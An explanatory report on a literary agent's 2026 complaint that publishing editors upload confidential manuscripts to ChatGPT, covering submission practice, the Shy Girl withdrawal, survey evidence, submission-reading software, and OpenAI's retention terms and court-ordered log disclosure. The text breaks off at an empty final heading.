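# Literary agents' complaint that editors run confidential manuscripts through ChatGPT

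## How manuscripts reach editors, and what happened with Shy Girl

On 2 April 2026 the British book-trade magazine *The Bookseller* reported a complaint from Gordon Wise, a literary agent at Curtis Brown, that some publishing editors were uploading confidential manuscripts to ChatGPT to read them quickly. The next day, AI Humanist's *Please understand whatever you feed to AI you publish in AI* quoted a statement in which Wise called this irresponsible because it hands an author's property to an outside company. In the same statement, he said that talk at the London Book Fair in March suggested the habit was widespread.

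The complaint concerns the stage in a book's sale after an agent has sent out the manuscript and before any publisher has bought it. A literary agent works for the author, finding a publisher and negotiating the terms in return for a commission. The editors in question work for publishers, read what agents send and propose which books to buy. Agents send them submissions, which are unpublished manuscripts or, for much non-fiction, proposals for books not yet written.

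ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, is a chatbot, a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a user types. It runs on a large language model, a set of numbers that a computer has tuned on enormous quantities of text until the model can predict which words are likely to come next. Times Higher Education's *Editing companies are stealing unpublished research to train their AI* compares such models to predictive text, which once completed single words and now produces whole passages. A user can also attach a file, such as a novel, and ask for a summary. The model writes the summary in the same way, a piece at a time, using the novel's text as part of its input.

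### From author to contract

Most first-time novelists have to finish a book before they look for an agent, and they usually approach several, a stage known as querying. Dorn (2026), in *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI*, describes waiting and stress at every step. Authors put up with it because the mainstream publishers do not accept unsolicited manuscripts. A large agency can receive up to 15,000 approaches a year (Phillips, 2020, *The Modern Literary Agent*), or about 60 every working day. The author sends a synopsis and a few chapters, and an agent who sees promise in them asks for the rest. Some agencies bring in specialist readers to help with the submissions, so more than one person may read the text even at this stage.

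An agent who takes the author on then edits the book, sometimes line by line. Publishers used to do more of this, and Phillips says much of the work has in effect moved to the agencies, partly because a manuscript that needs little editing is easier to sell. The agent earns nothing until a publisher buys the book. The commission starts at 15%, which is £750 on an advance of £5,000.

Agents then submit the manuscript to editors whose taste they know, often several at once. One agent whom Penguin interviewed keeps a first-round list, with a second and third in reserve in case the first "doesn't go to plan". In *The submissions process*, an editor of commercial fiction who writes as honesteditor gives the example of a first round of ten editors.

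An editor who loves the book still has to persuade the rest of the company. The Society of Young Publishers' *The Early Editorial Process* describes a common order in which the editor may show the text to the wider editorial team, to hear whether it suits the publisher's list, and then to publicity, marketing, rights and sales staff, to hear how it might sell. The editor Kaiya Shang told Penguin (2024) that finance staff read it too. Editors then take turns pitching at an acquisitions meeting. Before the meeting, each editor circulates the manuscript and a "vision document" supporting the pitch, according to honesteditor's *Acquisitions Meetings*. Phillips quotes the American agent Sterling Lord, who called this arrangement "committee publishing".

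If the colleagues agree, the publisher makes an offer. It may be the only bidder, or the agent may run an auction. An editor afraid of losing the book can try a pre-empt, an early offer meant to close the sale before rivals bid. The contract comes later and may cover only some of the rights. Agents like to sell British, American and translation rights separately, and usually hold back the right to sell extracts to newspapers.

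Many people may therefore have the manuscript before the author has a contract with any of their employers. If ten editors receive it and three of them each pass it to eight colleagues, 34 people outside the agency will have it. People in the trade don't regard this as a leak, because everyone who has the manuscript is helping to decide whether to buy it.

The expectation that a submitted manuscript will go no further rests largely on custom and shared interest. The author may still be revising, and a non-fiction proposal may contain an idea that somebody else could write up faster. The book's value to both the agent and a publisher hoping to buy it depends partly on nobody having seen it, especially where newspaper extracts are concerned. The law of confidence can also bind a recipient who has signed nothing. Authors seem to see this as a matter of trust. *Author editor relationships in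 the age of AI* (Rae, 2026) quotes an unpublished writer who, commenting on *The Bookseller*'s report, wrote of having "entrusted" a manuscript to someone who might then upload it. Authors and agents expect the file to be shared with a publisher's staff, such as a sales director, but not with OpenAI.

### How long a novel takes to read

At an assumed 250 words a minute, a 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read, or longer if the editor takes notes or rereads a chapter. Five such novels in a week would take 30 hours, and the editor would still have to edit the books already under contract, brief designers and attend meetings. Editors do not finish every manuscript, since a weak opening can lead them to reject one within minutes. The manuscripts they read in full are mostly the ones they might want to buy, and rival editors may well be reading those at the same time.

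Speed matters most there. Melissa Cox, who bought the romantic comedy *Annie Knows Everything* for Zaffre, part of Bonnier Books UK, mentioned 24-hour pre-empts and "the fear that another editor will beat you to it" in the company's announcement. Six hours of reading takes up a quarter of that time before any colleague has opened the file.

How overworked editors are is harder to establish. Dorn asked more than 30 editors how they were dealing with AI-generated submissions, and none would tell her anything. Her account of editors short on time and sometimes skipping steps relies heavily on one anonymous worker in corporate publishing. That worker also said the layoffs had mostly hit managing editors, who oversee a book's production, and copy editors, who check its grammar and facts. Most of these people don't read submissions. Still, Phillips noted in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, that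 in-house editors had less time to edit because their other duties had grown.

Editors are also tempted to use a chatbot before the acquisitions meeting, where they need a quick way to say what the book is. For honesteditor, that is the hook, the strong central concept on which the pitch depends. Dorn stresses "comps", the comparable and preferably successful books that show there is a market. A chatbot can produce a plot summary and a list of comps in about a minute, and editors were asking for both, according to AI Humanist's account of *The Bookseller*'s report.

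### The Shy Girl case

When that report appeared, the trade was already arguing about authors' use of AI. In February 2025, Mia Ballard had self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman in debt who agrees to live as a rich man's pet. By the spring it had reached the top of Amazon's horror chart. Dorn, citing early coverage in *The Bookseller*, reports that a commissioning editor at Wildfire, an imprint (a publisher's brand name) within the Hachette group, then bought it directly from Ballard, without an agent. Such purchases are still fairly rare, but publishers looking for hits increasingly consider self-published books that have already found readers. To Vima reports that agents and editors consider AI use especially common among self-published books.

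Editors at two Hachette imprints, Wildfire and Orbit, took on *Shy Girl*. Wildfire's edition went on sale in Britain on 6 November 2025, according to Hachette UK's *Shy Girl* page. Orbit was to publish the American edition, and its editor Angelica Chong acquired the North American rights from Wildfire, according to Hachette Book Group's *Acquisition Announcement*.

Readers had voiced doubts well before the British edition. In May 2025, one wrote on Reddit that the odd formatting had at first seemed meant to show the heroine losing her mind, but now looked like AI. Wall recounts in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* that another Reddit user, who claimed to be a book editor, complained that nearly every noun had an adjective, most actions came with a simile, and descriptions came in threes. According to Dorn, the word "sharp" appears more than 180 times. None of this proves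 that AI wrote the book, since people write repetitively too. The later accusations also drew on an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text.

Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl* in March 2026. Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* approached the company with what it presented as evidence that Ballard had relied heavily on AI, and that a day later Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies. Hachette told the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch that Orbit had decided to cancel "prior to article", according to Somers's *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (2026). The two accounts can both be true if Orbit decided after the newspaper's call and before its story ran. But Hachette also told the *Times* that it had carried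 out a thorough and lengthy review, which would not fit into one day. Either the review began before the newspaper called, or it was not lengthy.

Sources also disagree about the planned American publication date. The publisher, Hachette, gave April 2026 in its acquisition announcement, and Hachette Book Group's sales page for *Shy Girl* listed 7 April. Publishers Weekly's *Shy Girl* (2026), a review from 27 January, also gives April. Newser, writing on 20 March, gives 19 May, and The Washington Times (2026) says May. A postponement would explain the difference, but none of these sources mentions one.

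Ballard denies using AI to write the book. She says that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version used AI without her knowledge, and that she cannot give details because she is planning legal action. Hachette has not said publicly who or what it thinks wrote *Shy Girl*. Wall, writing soon after the withdrawal, found no consensus on the question.

The case differs from what Wise complained about. No agent had submitted the manuscript in confidence, and anyone could already buy the text on Amazon. Nor do these reports suggest that an editor at Wildfire or Orbit used a chatbot to assess it. But the case did make people ask how closely publishers read. Dorn quotes a hopeful author on Reddit who had heard for years how rigorous the industry was, and who now concluded that "seemingly no one in the process of publishing it noticed or cared". To a writer who thought this,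 a report two weeks later that editors were having ChatGPT do their reading must have sounded like an explanation, though there is no evidence that it explains what happened with Shy Girl.

Jennifer Weltz, president of the Jean V. Naggar Literary Agency in New York, blamed the affair on a lack of communication and transparency, she told Publishers Weekly. Hannah Bowman, who chairs the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents, asked for clarity about how "any party" uses AI tools, which includes publishers. Hachette requires authors to disclose their use of AI. It uses AI itself for tasks it classes as "operational" rather than "creative", such as short marketing texts, but concedes that the line can be difficult to draw.

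Summarising a submission is hard to place on either side of that line. A publisher may see it as office work that speeds up preparation for a meeting, but for the author it is when somebody decides whether to take on the book. In *Agents and publishers confront AI use in submissions*, Friedman reports agents' worries about what authors send them, then asks whether writers can trust agents and publishers not to feed their work into AI.

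## What the agents said, and how much evidence there is

Wise was an editor before he became an agent. According to Duotrope's *Gordon Wise*, his profile in a directory for writers, he started as a student bookseller in 1989, spent nearly fifteen years as an editor and then publishing director at companies including Pan Macmillan and John Murray, a Hachette imprint, and moved to Curtis Brown in 2005. He has also been president of the Association of Authors' Agents, the British agents' trade body. So he knows the job of the editors he was complaining about, and he has reason to be careful in public because he sells to them. He also has an interest in the dispute, because his income comes from authors, who pay him partly to protect their work.

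In Heloise Wood's report for *The Bookseller*, Wise complained mainly about the security risk of handing manuscripts to "ChatGPT or other open AI platforms", which he called "not responsible behaviour". The quoted parts of his statement do not describe any leak or stolen text.

*On Hachette's Internal Use of AI*, an essay by the novelist Mesha Maren published in Zona Motel on 15 April, quotes another of his objections. Instead of "editors personally considering material", he said, submissions were "allegedly being put through OpenAI" to produce summaries, comparisons and overviews. Better data protection would not solve this, because agents choose editors for their taste and want to know what those editors think of a novel.

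The comparisons Wise mentioned are probably the comps an editor needs for the acquisitions meeting. An editor who has read and loved a novel might still ask a chatbot for them. Wise's security complaint applies equally to that editor and to one who has read only the summary, though most authors would mind far more if the editor hadn't read the novel.

Wise told *The Bookseller* that publishers, agents and authors should all want to protect human creativity while recognising that AI is useful "if used responsibly". He did not ask publishers to give it up, and he seems not to have said what responsible use on a submission would look like. A business account, which an employer buys under its own data terms, might satisfy his concerns about security.

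Wise's phrase "open AI platforms" is ambiguous. It most naturally means platforms open to the public, that is, consumer chatbots, but the words Maren quotes name the company OpenAI, which also sells business accounts. If Wise meant the company, his complaint could extend to an editor whose employer had bought ChatGPT for the whole office. "Open AI" and "OpenAI" sound the same, so a reporter taking notes could have written either.

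### What Wise had heard

Wise relied on conversations at the London Book Fair, where agents and editors meet to trade rights, and did not claim to have seen an editor upload anything. He said those conversations "have indicated" that this "seems to have become a widely adopted practice". With that wording and the "allegedly" in Maren's quotation, he was fairly open about passing on what other people had told him.

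The strength of this evidence depends on who was talking. An editor who told Wise that she ran manuscripts through ChatGPT herself would be a direct witness, and three or four such admissions from different companies would be serious evidence. Agents telling one another that editors do it would be much weaker evidence. At a fair, a dozen people can hear about one incident by the second afternoon, and someone who hears about it from several of them may think there were several incidents. The quotes from Wise don't show which kind of conversation he had. He named no editor, publisher or book, so nobody outside those conversations can check what was said.

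He might have withheld names even if he had them. Naming an editor could end their career and invite a libel claim, and would be unlikely to help Curtis Brown's authors at that editor's publisher. Editors also have their own reasons to stay silent. Dorn approached more than 30 editors about AI-generated submissions and got nothing from any of them. Editors would probably stay silent whether running manuscripts through ChatGPT was common or rare.

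Wood also quoted Clare Alexander of the agency Aitken Alexander. She said that rights teams, the staff who license authors' work, were trying to find "robust wording" for contracts to protect that work, and to learn how far different publishers "are or are not using AI tools". She admitted that this had been "difficult". Her comments don't back up what Wise said, but they show that even people who regularly negotiate with publishers had to ask which of them used AI.

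An agent at Greyhound Literary had already rewritten the agency's standard translation licence to require publishers to appoint a qualified human translator, and wondered how long it would be before a publisher called this unacceptable. An agent can recognise a bad machine translation by reading it, but has no such evidence when an editor reads a ChatGPT summary in private and then deletes it.

Readers of *The Bookseller* disagreed in the comments. The unpublished writer who had spoken of having "entrusted" a manuscript called the report "so depressing to read". Another reader found it "inconceivable" that people in publishing would not upload manuscripts to cut their workload, and thought the practice was "inevitable", but that this didn't make it legitimate. This reader was reasoning from motive that some editors must be using ChatGPT, because they have more to read than they have time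 for and a free tool shortens the reading. That's a reasonable guess, but anyone could have made it before Wise spoke, so it adds nothing to his evidence.

None of the accounts that quote the report includes a reply from a publisher. A publisher could truthfully say that it forbids the practice and still not know whether it happens, since an editor can upload a file from a personal phone or a laptop at home.

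Even if "widely adopted" was an exaggeration, a practice confined to a small minority of editors could still affect a good share of the novels that agents send out. If one editor in twenty puts submissions through a consumer chatbot, and an agent sends a novel to ten editors without knowing their habits, the chance that none of them uploads it is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 40%. At one editor in fifty, it is still about 18%. Nobody knows the true rate, and editors in the same office may well share habits, which would change these figures.

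### How the claim changed in retelling

Wood's headline referred to "some editors" uploading manuscripts and ended with the words "agent claims". Bruce Barcott, who founded AI Humanist and also works for a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, dropped both qualifications within a day. He told subscribers on 3 April that *The Bookseller* had "revealed" that editors were "now routinely" feeding entire manuscripts to chatbots.

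Barcott did quote two sentences from Wise directly underneath, including the cautious "seems to have become", so anyone who kept reading could compare the wording. The phrase "widely adopted" in those sentences also partly supports Barcott's wording. But a practice can be widely adopted without being routine, as it would be if half the editors in London had each tried ChatGPT on one manuscript. The stronger word suited the newsletter's larger argument that giving text to a chatbot amounts to publishing it.

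Others were more careful. Jane Friedman's *Editors and publishers using AI for manuscript summaries* kept the phrase "some editors" and said that the claim came from conversations at the London Book Fair. Maren wrote that some editors were "allegedly" using ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which goes a little beyond the summaries and comparisons mentioned in her quote from Wise.

On 16 April the Authors Guild (2026), an American writers' organisation, responded with a statement. It expressed concern about "reports" that some publishing professionals were uploading manuscripts and authors' personal information to get summaries, assessments and marketing copy. Neither personal information nor marketing copy appears in the quoted parts of Wise's statement. The Guild may have heard more from its own members. It may also have been listing everything it wanted publishers to stop, since it was also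 proposing a contract clause.

Later descriptions of the original report included the Guild's additions. *Authors Guild addresses publishers’ AI use*, a post on the forum of the book-recommendation site BookBrowse, says *The Bookseller* reported that editors had been uploading authors' personal information. Jane Friedman's *Authors Guild adds a new AI clause to their model contract* distinguishes *The Bookseller*'s report of summarising without explicit permission from the Guild's response.

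The Romance Studio's *Authors Guild Proposes New AI Safeguards for Publishing Contracts* described a "growing practice", but nobody had measured how common the practice was, let alone whether it was growing. Another account from that spring dropped the "some" from "some editors" and described editors uploading manuscripts to "OpenAI software". That phrase looks like a mistake for "open AI platforms", but Wise himself named the company, if Maren quotes him correctly.

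By May, an author searching the web would have found half a dozen pages that appeared to confirm one another. They all draw on Wood's article, though the Guild may also have heard about the practice independently. The article's information on how common the practice is comes from what Wise heard at one fair.

### Surveys of AI use in publishing

A survey could show how common the practice is, but those that exist covered AI at work generally. *The Bookseller* ran one in 2025, which Wood also wrote up. Publishers Weekly's *Book Industry Is Divided Over AI Adoption Says BISG Survey* reported that the Book Industry Study Group (BISG), an American trade body, surveyed the North American book trade the same year. BookNet Canada's *Results from the AI use across the North American book industry survey* (2026) later gave the main results. BISG and BookNet Canada repeated the survey in summer 2026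 and received 771 responses, according to BISG's *AI in Publishing 2026* (2026).

The German blog post *KI im Buchmarkt 2026* (Literatur & Technologie, 2026) discusses the 2026 results in more detail and compares them with a survey by the Börsenverein, the German book trade association. *Baromètre 2026 de l'usage de l'IA dans les maisons d'édition en France* (Sutton, 2026) reports figures for France that the publishers' association SNE and two partner organisations presented on 1 December.

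| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Bookseller*, 2025 | People working in the trade | 22% "very much encouraged" to use generative AI | 68% say their company has a policy |
| BISG, 2025 (Publishers Weekly) | 559 people, including librarians and retailers | 46% use it as individuals; 48% say their organisation does | Under 30% of organisations have an official policy |
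| BISG and BookNet Canada, 2026 (Literatur & Technologie) | 771 people from the same range of jobs | 38% as individuals; 63% say their organisation does | 24% of employees don't know how their employer protects intellectual property from AI |
| Börsenverein, winter 2025/26 (Literatur & Technologie) | 196 responses, all from publishers | 49% use it in marketing or plan to | 31% have a binding written policy |
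| SNE and partners, 2026 (Sutton) | French publishers | 72% use it | 38% have an internal charter |

These figures show that AI is now common in publishers' offices, which makes Wise's claim easier to believe, but none of them measures how many editors have put a submission through a chatbot.

*The Bookseller*'s figures are about what employers tell their staff. An editor whose company very much encourages AI use may use it for nothing riskier than catalogue copy. Knowing that a company has a policy doesn't settle much either, because the policy could permit or forbid uploading manuscripts. The gap between 68% in *The Bookseller*'s survey and under 30% in BISG's is probably due partly to who answered. BISG included libraries, shops and freelance consultants. Also, when individual employees answer about their company, a big publisher with a policy can be counted many times.

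BISG's question about what kind of AI organisations use is more relevant. In 2025, only 27% said they had closed or enterprise models, roughly what a business account provides. Brooke Horn, who presented the results, allowed "a little bit of wiggle room" because some respondents may not have known what the terms meant or what their employer had bought. Still, many organisations using AI in the year before Wise spoke had apparently not paid for protected access.

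By summer 2026 that had changed, and 61% of organisations used enterprise products. But 57% of the people who used AI individually used freely available tools such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Individual users made up 38% of respondents, so this is about 22% of all respondents. The survey also found 12% working through private accounts without safeguards. These percentages come closest to measuring the behaviour Wise described, but they include people who have never handled an unpublished novel, and a librarian who asks ChatGPT to tidy an email counts the same as an editor who uploads a book.

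Individual use fell from 46% to 38% between the two years, which could reflect warier staff or a change in who answered. The 2026 sample was 38% larger, and the freelancers in it made little use of AI, with 90% of authors and 80% of translators avoiding it entirely. If freelancers made up a larger share of respondents in the second year, the average would have fallen even if editors used AI as much as before.

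Editorial work was among the four most common uses of AI by organisations in 2025. "Editorial" can mean checking grammar, compiling an index or reading a submission, and the published result doesn't separate them. Literatur & Technologie concludes from the 2026 report that manuscripts and editing remain taboo, and that people in the trade use AI mainly for administration and marketing, but also for data analysis, research and improving the catalogue data that help buyers find a book. That may be right, but people tend not to admit taboo behaviour to their trade association, so a low figure for manuscripts would be weak evidence that nobody was uploading them.

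Some of Horn's remarks suggest how an editor could come to upload a manuscript against an employer's wishes. Respondents told BISG that they liked AI and found it efficient, but that their office had a policy against it. An editor in that position could still get a summary by using a personal account. Other respondents opposed AI themselves, but their organisation had made it part of the workflow. Literatur & Technologie reported that in 2026 management was driving adoption at 61% of organisations with more than 100 staff, and that many employees felt subtle pressure to use the tools without much training. At these larger organisations, 34% of staff did not know how their employer kept intellectual property away from AI, compared with 24% overall. An editor there might upload a submission believing that the company approved.

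The French figures offer limited reassurance. Among the publishers that use AI, 83% favour either tools built into ordinary office software or what Sutton calls "environnements propriétaires" (proprietary environments). That term might mean systems the publisher controls, but it might also cover any commercial product, including ChatGPT. AI use is also frequent, with 57% of those questioned using it at least once a week.

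### Inside Hachette and other publishers

Accounts from inside particular companies add some detail, mostly about books the company has already bought. The anonymous worker in corporate publishing whom Dorn interviewed for the New Statesman (2026) said that operational staff certainly used AI and found it useful day to day. The worker also described talk of having it write back-cover blurbs and do administrative jobs that might once have gone to junior assistants. Blurbs are written late, once the book is under contract and its cover is under way. Assistants often read submissions too, so replacing them with software would leave a publisher short of readers, but the worker's examples were about other tasks.

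After Hachette dropped *Shy Girl*, Maren looked into whether the company was using AI. She found that it had been in touch with Alighieria, a Spanish firm whose software corrects grammar and style, checks facts, translates, compiles indexes, and writes synopses and press releases. Alighieria's co-founder, Antonio J. Rodríguez, confirmed the contact but declined to give details. An employee of Little, Brown, a Hachette imprint, told Maren that staff were happy to learn about tools that help production editors "with repetitive tasks". Hachette's representatives did not respond.

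Maren's essay at first said that Hachette had "negotiated" with Alighieria. On 23 April Rodríguez wrote that his firm was not working with Hachette Livre, the French parent company, and had never had a commercial relationship with it. The magazine changed "negotiated" to "talked". The remaining claim is only that a publisher heard about software from a salesman, which probably happens at most publishers every month. Production editors prepare finished books for the printer and don't usually decide which manuscripts to buy, so even a signed contract with Alighieria would have been weak evidence about submissions.

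Maren also found that recent contracts at Knopf, an American publisher, let the company use a book with AI tools it controls, for jobs such as indexing and writing book club questions. A writer submitting a manuscript has signed no such contract, so an editor reading the submission cannot cite that permission. The jobs named in the clause also come much later in the publishing process.

### Software sold for reading submissions

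Some publishers have openly used AI software built to read submissions. These tools do much of what Wise complained about, and trade magazines covered them as a business story before people were talking about ChatGPT at the London Book Fair.

At the Frankfurt Book Fair, MyPoolitzer, a Berlin company that makes software for managing submissions, demonstrated a system for rating manuscripts. According to The Bookseller's *Agents wary after MyPoolitzer launches AI-assisted submissions software at Frankfurt*, the system combines a large language model with older methods of analysing text. It scores each manuscript from 0 to 100, based on how well the style and genre fit, what rating readers would probably give it, and how well it might sell. Jost-Tilo Gehrke, the chief executive, said it would save time and improve selection.

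Somebody who reads a summary must still form an opinion of the manuscript, but a score can replace that opinion. A busy agent could decide to open only the manuscripts that score above 70, and would then reject the others unread, including some that the agent might have loved.

*The Bookseller* asked two agents what they thought. Cathryn Summerhayes, a colleague of Wise's at Curtis Brown, was curious to see the system work but feared it would pick out only what was "incredibly obvious". She represents the experimental novelist Rebecca Watson, whose books she thinks brilliant, and suspected that a machine would make no sense of them. Laetitia Rutherford of Watson Little thought AI analysis more relevant to genre fiction, which she was not looking for, and said she would resist using it on manuscripts. Both were worried about taste, and in the article neither mentions confidentiality, which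 became Wise's first complaint.

MyPoolitzer was selling to agents as well as editors. Agents also hold confidential manuscripts, usually far more than any editor does, and an overworked agent has the same reasons to want a quick summary. BISG found in 2025 that individual operators, a group that included agents, freelancers and authors, used AI less than anyone else in the trade. This is somewhat reassuring for authors, but the group is too mixed to support much of a conclusion about agents alone.

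In Britain the best-known tool is Storywise. Angry Robot, a science fiction imprint owned by Watkins Media, announced in 2024 that it would use Storywise to sort submissions from an open call, but dropped the plan after writers objected. But by June 2025 Watkins's deputy managing director, Vicky Hartley, was using the software to automate the handling of submissions so that editors would not lose good ones in crowded inboxes, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Publishing in 2025* (2025). People still decide what to publish, but Storywise's makers claim it can match manuscripts to individual editors' tastes, summarise them, write synopses, suggest comparable titles and offer critiques.

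Wise said editors were getting summaries and comparisons from ChatGPT, which Storywise also produces. An agent who objects to an editor skipping the reading has nearly as much reason to object to Storywise, since an editor can use a synopsis from either instead of reading the manuscript. The two cases differ on security. Watkins chose Storywise as a supplier, so somebody there could have asked how long it keeps a manuscript and whether it uses the text to train a model. An author who sends Watkins a novel can ask the same questions and knows whom to ask. If an editor uploads the novel through a personal ChatGPT account, the author doesn't know there is anything to ask about, and the publisher may not know either.

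## What happens to a manuscript given to a chatbot

Barcott told readers of AI Humanist that an editor who feeds an unpublished novel to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude has "effectively published" it. Whether he is right depends on where the text goes after the upload and whether anyone outside the publisher could retrieve it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which run these chatbots, each set their own terms and change them often. OpenAI's terms matter most here because Wise named ChatGPT.

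### A novel in a personal account

Suppose an editor uploads a novel to ChatGPT from a personal account and asks for a plot summary and comparable titles. As of 2 December 2026, OpenAI stores what consumers send on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere, so the novel may end up with a company the editor doesn't know of.

When an editor asks ChatGPT to summarize a manuscript, software passes the text to the model along with the request. Writing the summary doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model couldn't draw on the manuscript if a stranger asked about the novel a minute later. A record of the conversation stays on a server, much like an email.

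OpenAI keeps that record until the editor deletes it, even if the chat is archived, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* as of 19 November 2026. A deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days.

ChatGPT may also save a separate copy of the novel in an area of the account called Library or Space, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy. A file added to a "project", which groups related chats, stays until someone deletes the file or the project. An editor who kept a project for submissions could build up a year's worth of other people's unpublished books without meaning to.

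OpenAI can keep a deleted chat for longer than 30 days for security or legal reasons. More importantly for authors, it does not promise to delete content that it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from an account whose owner allows training, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also applies in Britain. De-identifying a chat removes the link to the editor, but the novel itself can remain. An editor who uploads a novel with training switched on and later deletes it can't be sure that every copy will be erased.

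By default, OpenAI can use conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts to train its models. This applies to the paid Plus and Pro plans as well as the free one, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, so a subscription alone doesn't keep a manuscript out of training. An editor can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in the settings under data controls, but this affects only new conversations.

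Even when a user has switched off training, OpenAI may train on an entire ChatGPT conversation if the user rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, according to the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. An editor who rates a synopsis this way could unintentionally release the manuscript pasted into that chat for training.

The most protective option on a personal account is a temporary chat. It stays out of the user's history, and OpenAI does not use it for training, though the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the editor saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and the account's usual settings apply.

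### Business accounts and publishers' own systems

Different terms apply to employers that buy ChatGPT Business or ChatGPT Enterprise for their staff. OpenAI does not train on their content unless they opt in. OpenAI (2026) also promises these customers that it encrypts their data, on the way to its servers and in storage, and that they own what they put in. The ownership promise applies only between OpenAI and its customer, so a publisher that uploads a novel it has not bought does not become its owner.

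The employer decides how long OpenAI keeps chats on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, but each user decides on the Business plan, as OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains. A publisher on the Business plan that wants rejected submissions deleted therefore has to trust every editor to do it.

Colleagues on the Business plan cannot open one another's chats unless somebody shares them, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. But administrators of a business account may be able to access users' content, according to the European privacy policy. Authors might welcome this, because if an agent asks whether anybody uploaded a particular novel, a publisher with a business account has some chance of finding out.

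A publisher can also build its own system, usually by writing software that sends text to a company's model through an API, a connection for programs rather than people. OpenAI does not train on API content by default and removes it from its logs after 30 days. Some business customers have a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the text or the reply. Even then, OpenAI has the manuscript while the model produces its reply.

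To keep the novel from reaching any AI company, the publisher would have to run a model on its own computers, using one whose weights anyone can download. The publisher would then be responsible for protecting the novel, as it already is for the manuscripts in its email. A purpose-built reading tool such as Storywise could use any of these arrangements under its own brand.

The table below summarizes the differences under OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 terms. The last two rows cover court orders in The New York Times's lawsuit against the company.

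| | Personal ChatGPT account | ChatGPT Business or Enterprise | Publisher's software using OpenAI's API | Downloaded model on the publisher's computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the novel | OpenAI and its service providers | OpenAI and its service providers | OpenAI and its service providers | Nobody outside the publisher |
| Training by OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the organisation opts in | No, unless the publisher opts in | Impossible |
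| How long OpenAI keeps it | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Business: until the user deletes it. Enterprise: as the employer decides. Then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in logs, or not at all under a zero-retention agreement | Never has it |
| Who can check what editors uploaded | Only the editor | Possibly the administrators | The publisher, if its software keeps records | The publisher, if its software keeps records |
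| Had to keep deleted chats in 2025 | Yes | Business: yes. Enterprise: no | Yes, except under a zero-retention agreement | No |
| Chats in the sample of 20 million | Some, from December 2022 to November 2024 | None | None | None |

### Court orders about ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Court orders in the case, which is unrelated to submissions, overrode settings that ChatGPT users had chosen.

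By late May 2025 the court had ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats and API content indefinitely, including chats that users deleted. The order exempted the Enterprise plan but not the cheaper plan for employers, then called Team and now Business. A publisher could have bought its editors Team accounts and told them to delete every submission, and OpenAI would still have had to keep the chats.

That obligation ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it was still holding a limited set of user data from April to September, under restricted access for legal purposes, because the *Times* wanted it kept. The company no longer had to keep conversations that began in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. If an editor in New York and an editor in London each uploaded a novel that June and deleted it the same afternoon, OpenAI may therefore have kept the New York editor's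 copy longer.

The newspapers also wanted to read the chats. They first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). By July 2025 they were asking for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, or 0.5% of its logs, and called this "surely more than enough", according to National Law Review. The newspapers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work.

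Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused in November, holding that chats without the newspapers' text were still relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein thought she had protected users' privacy adequately by limiting the number of chats, having OpenAI de-identify them and relying on an existing protective order. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has since complied.

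OpenAI drew the sample at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, so it contains nothing uploaded around the time of the 2026 London Book Fair. If the sample's 20 million chats were 0.5% of the logs from those two years, an editor's chat from that period had about a 1 in 200 chance of being included. OpenAI does not say whether the sample included attached files, but it would have included any plot summary in ChatGPT's reply. De-identification removes names, passwords and similar details, but it would do little to disguise the plot of a novel.

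Only the newspapers' outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hire can read the sample, and they are not allowed to make it public. They are looking for newspaper articles and have no obvious reason to care about an unpublished manuscript, so the commercial danger to most authors is slight.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, all from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the newspapers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They accused it of obstructing the release of ChatGPT logs, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), and of deleting some, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.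 As of late November, OpenAI's page on the case mentioned no decision on that motion, but the page lists mainly the rulings in the company's favour.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had still not decided the central question of fair use as of 2 November, so further orders about logs are possible. Anthropic also agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in a different lawsuit. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer at Platt Law, concluded that a court may one day see a user's chats regardless of their privacy settings.

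### Staff, hackers and shared links

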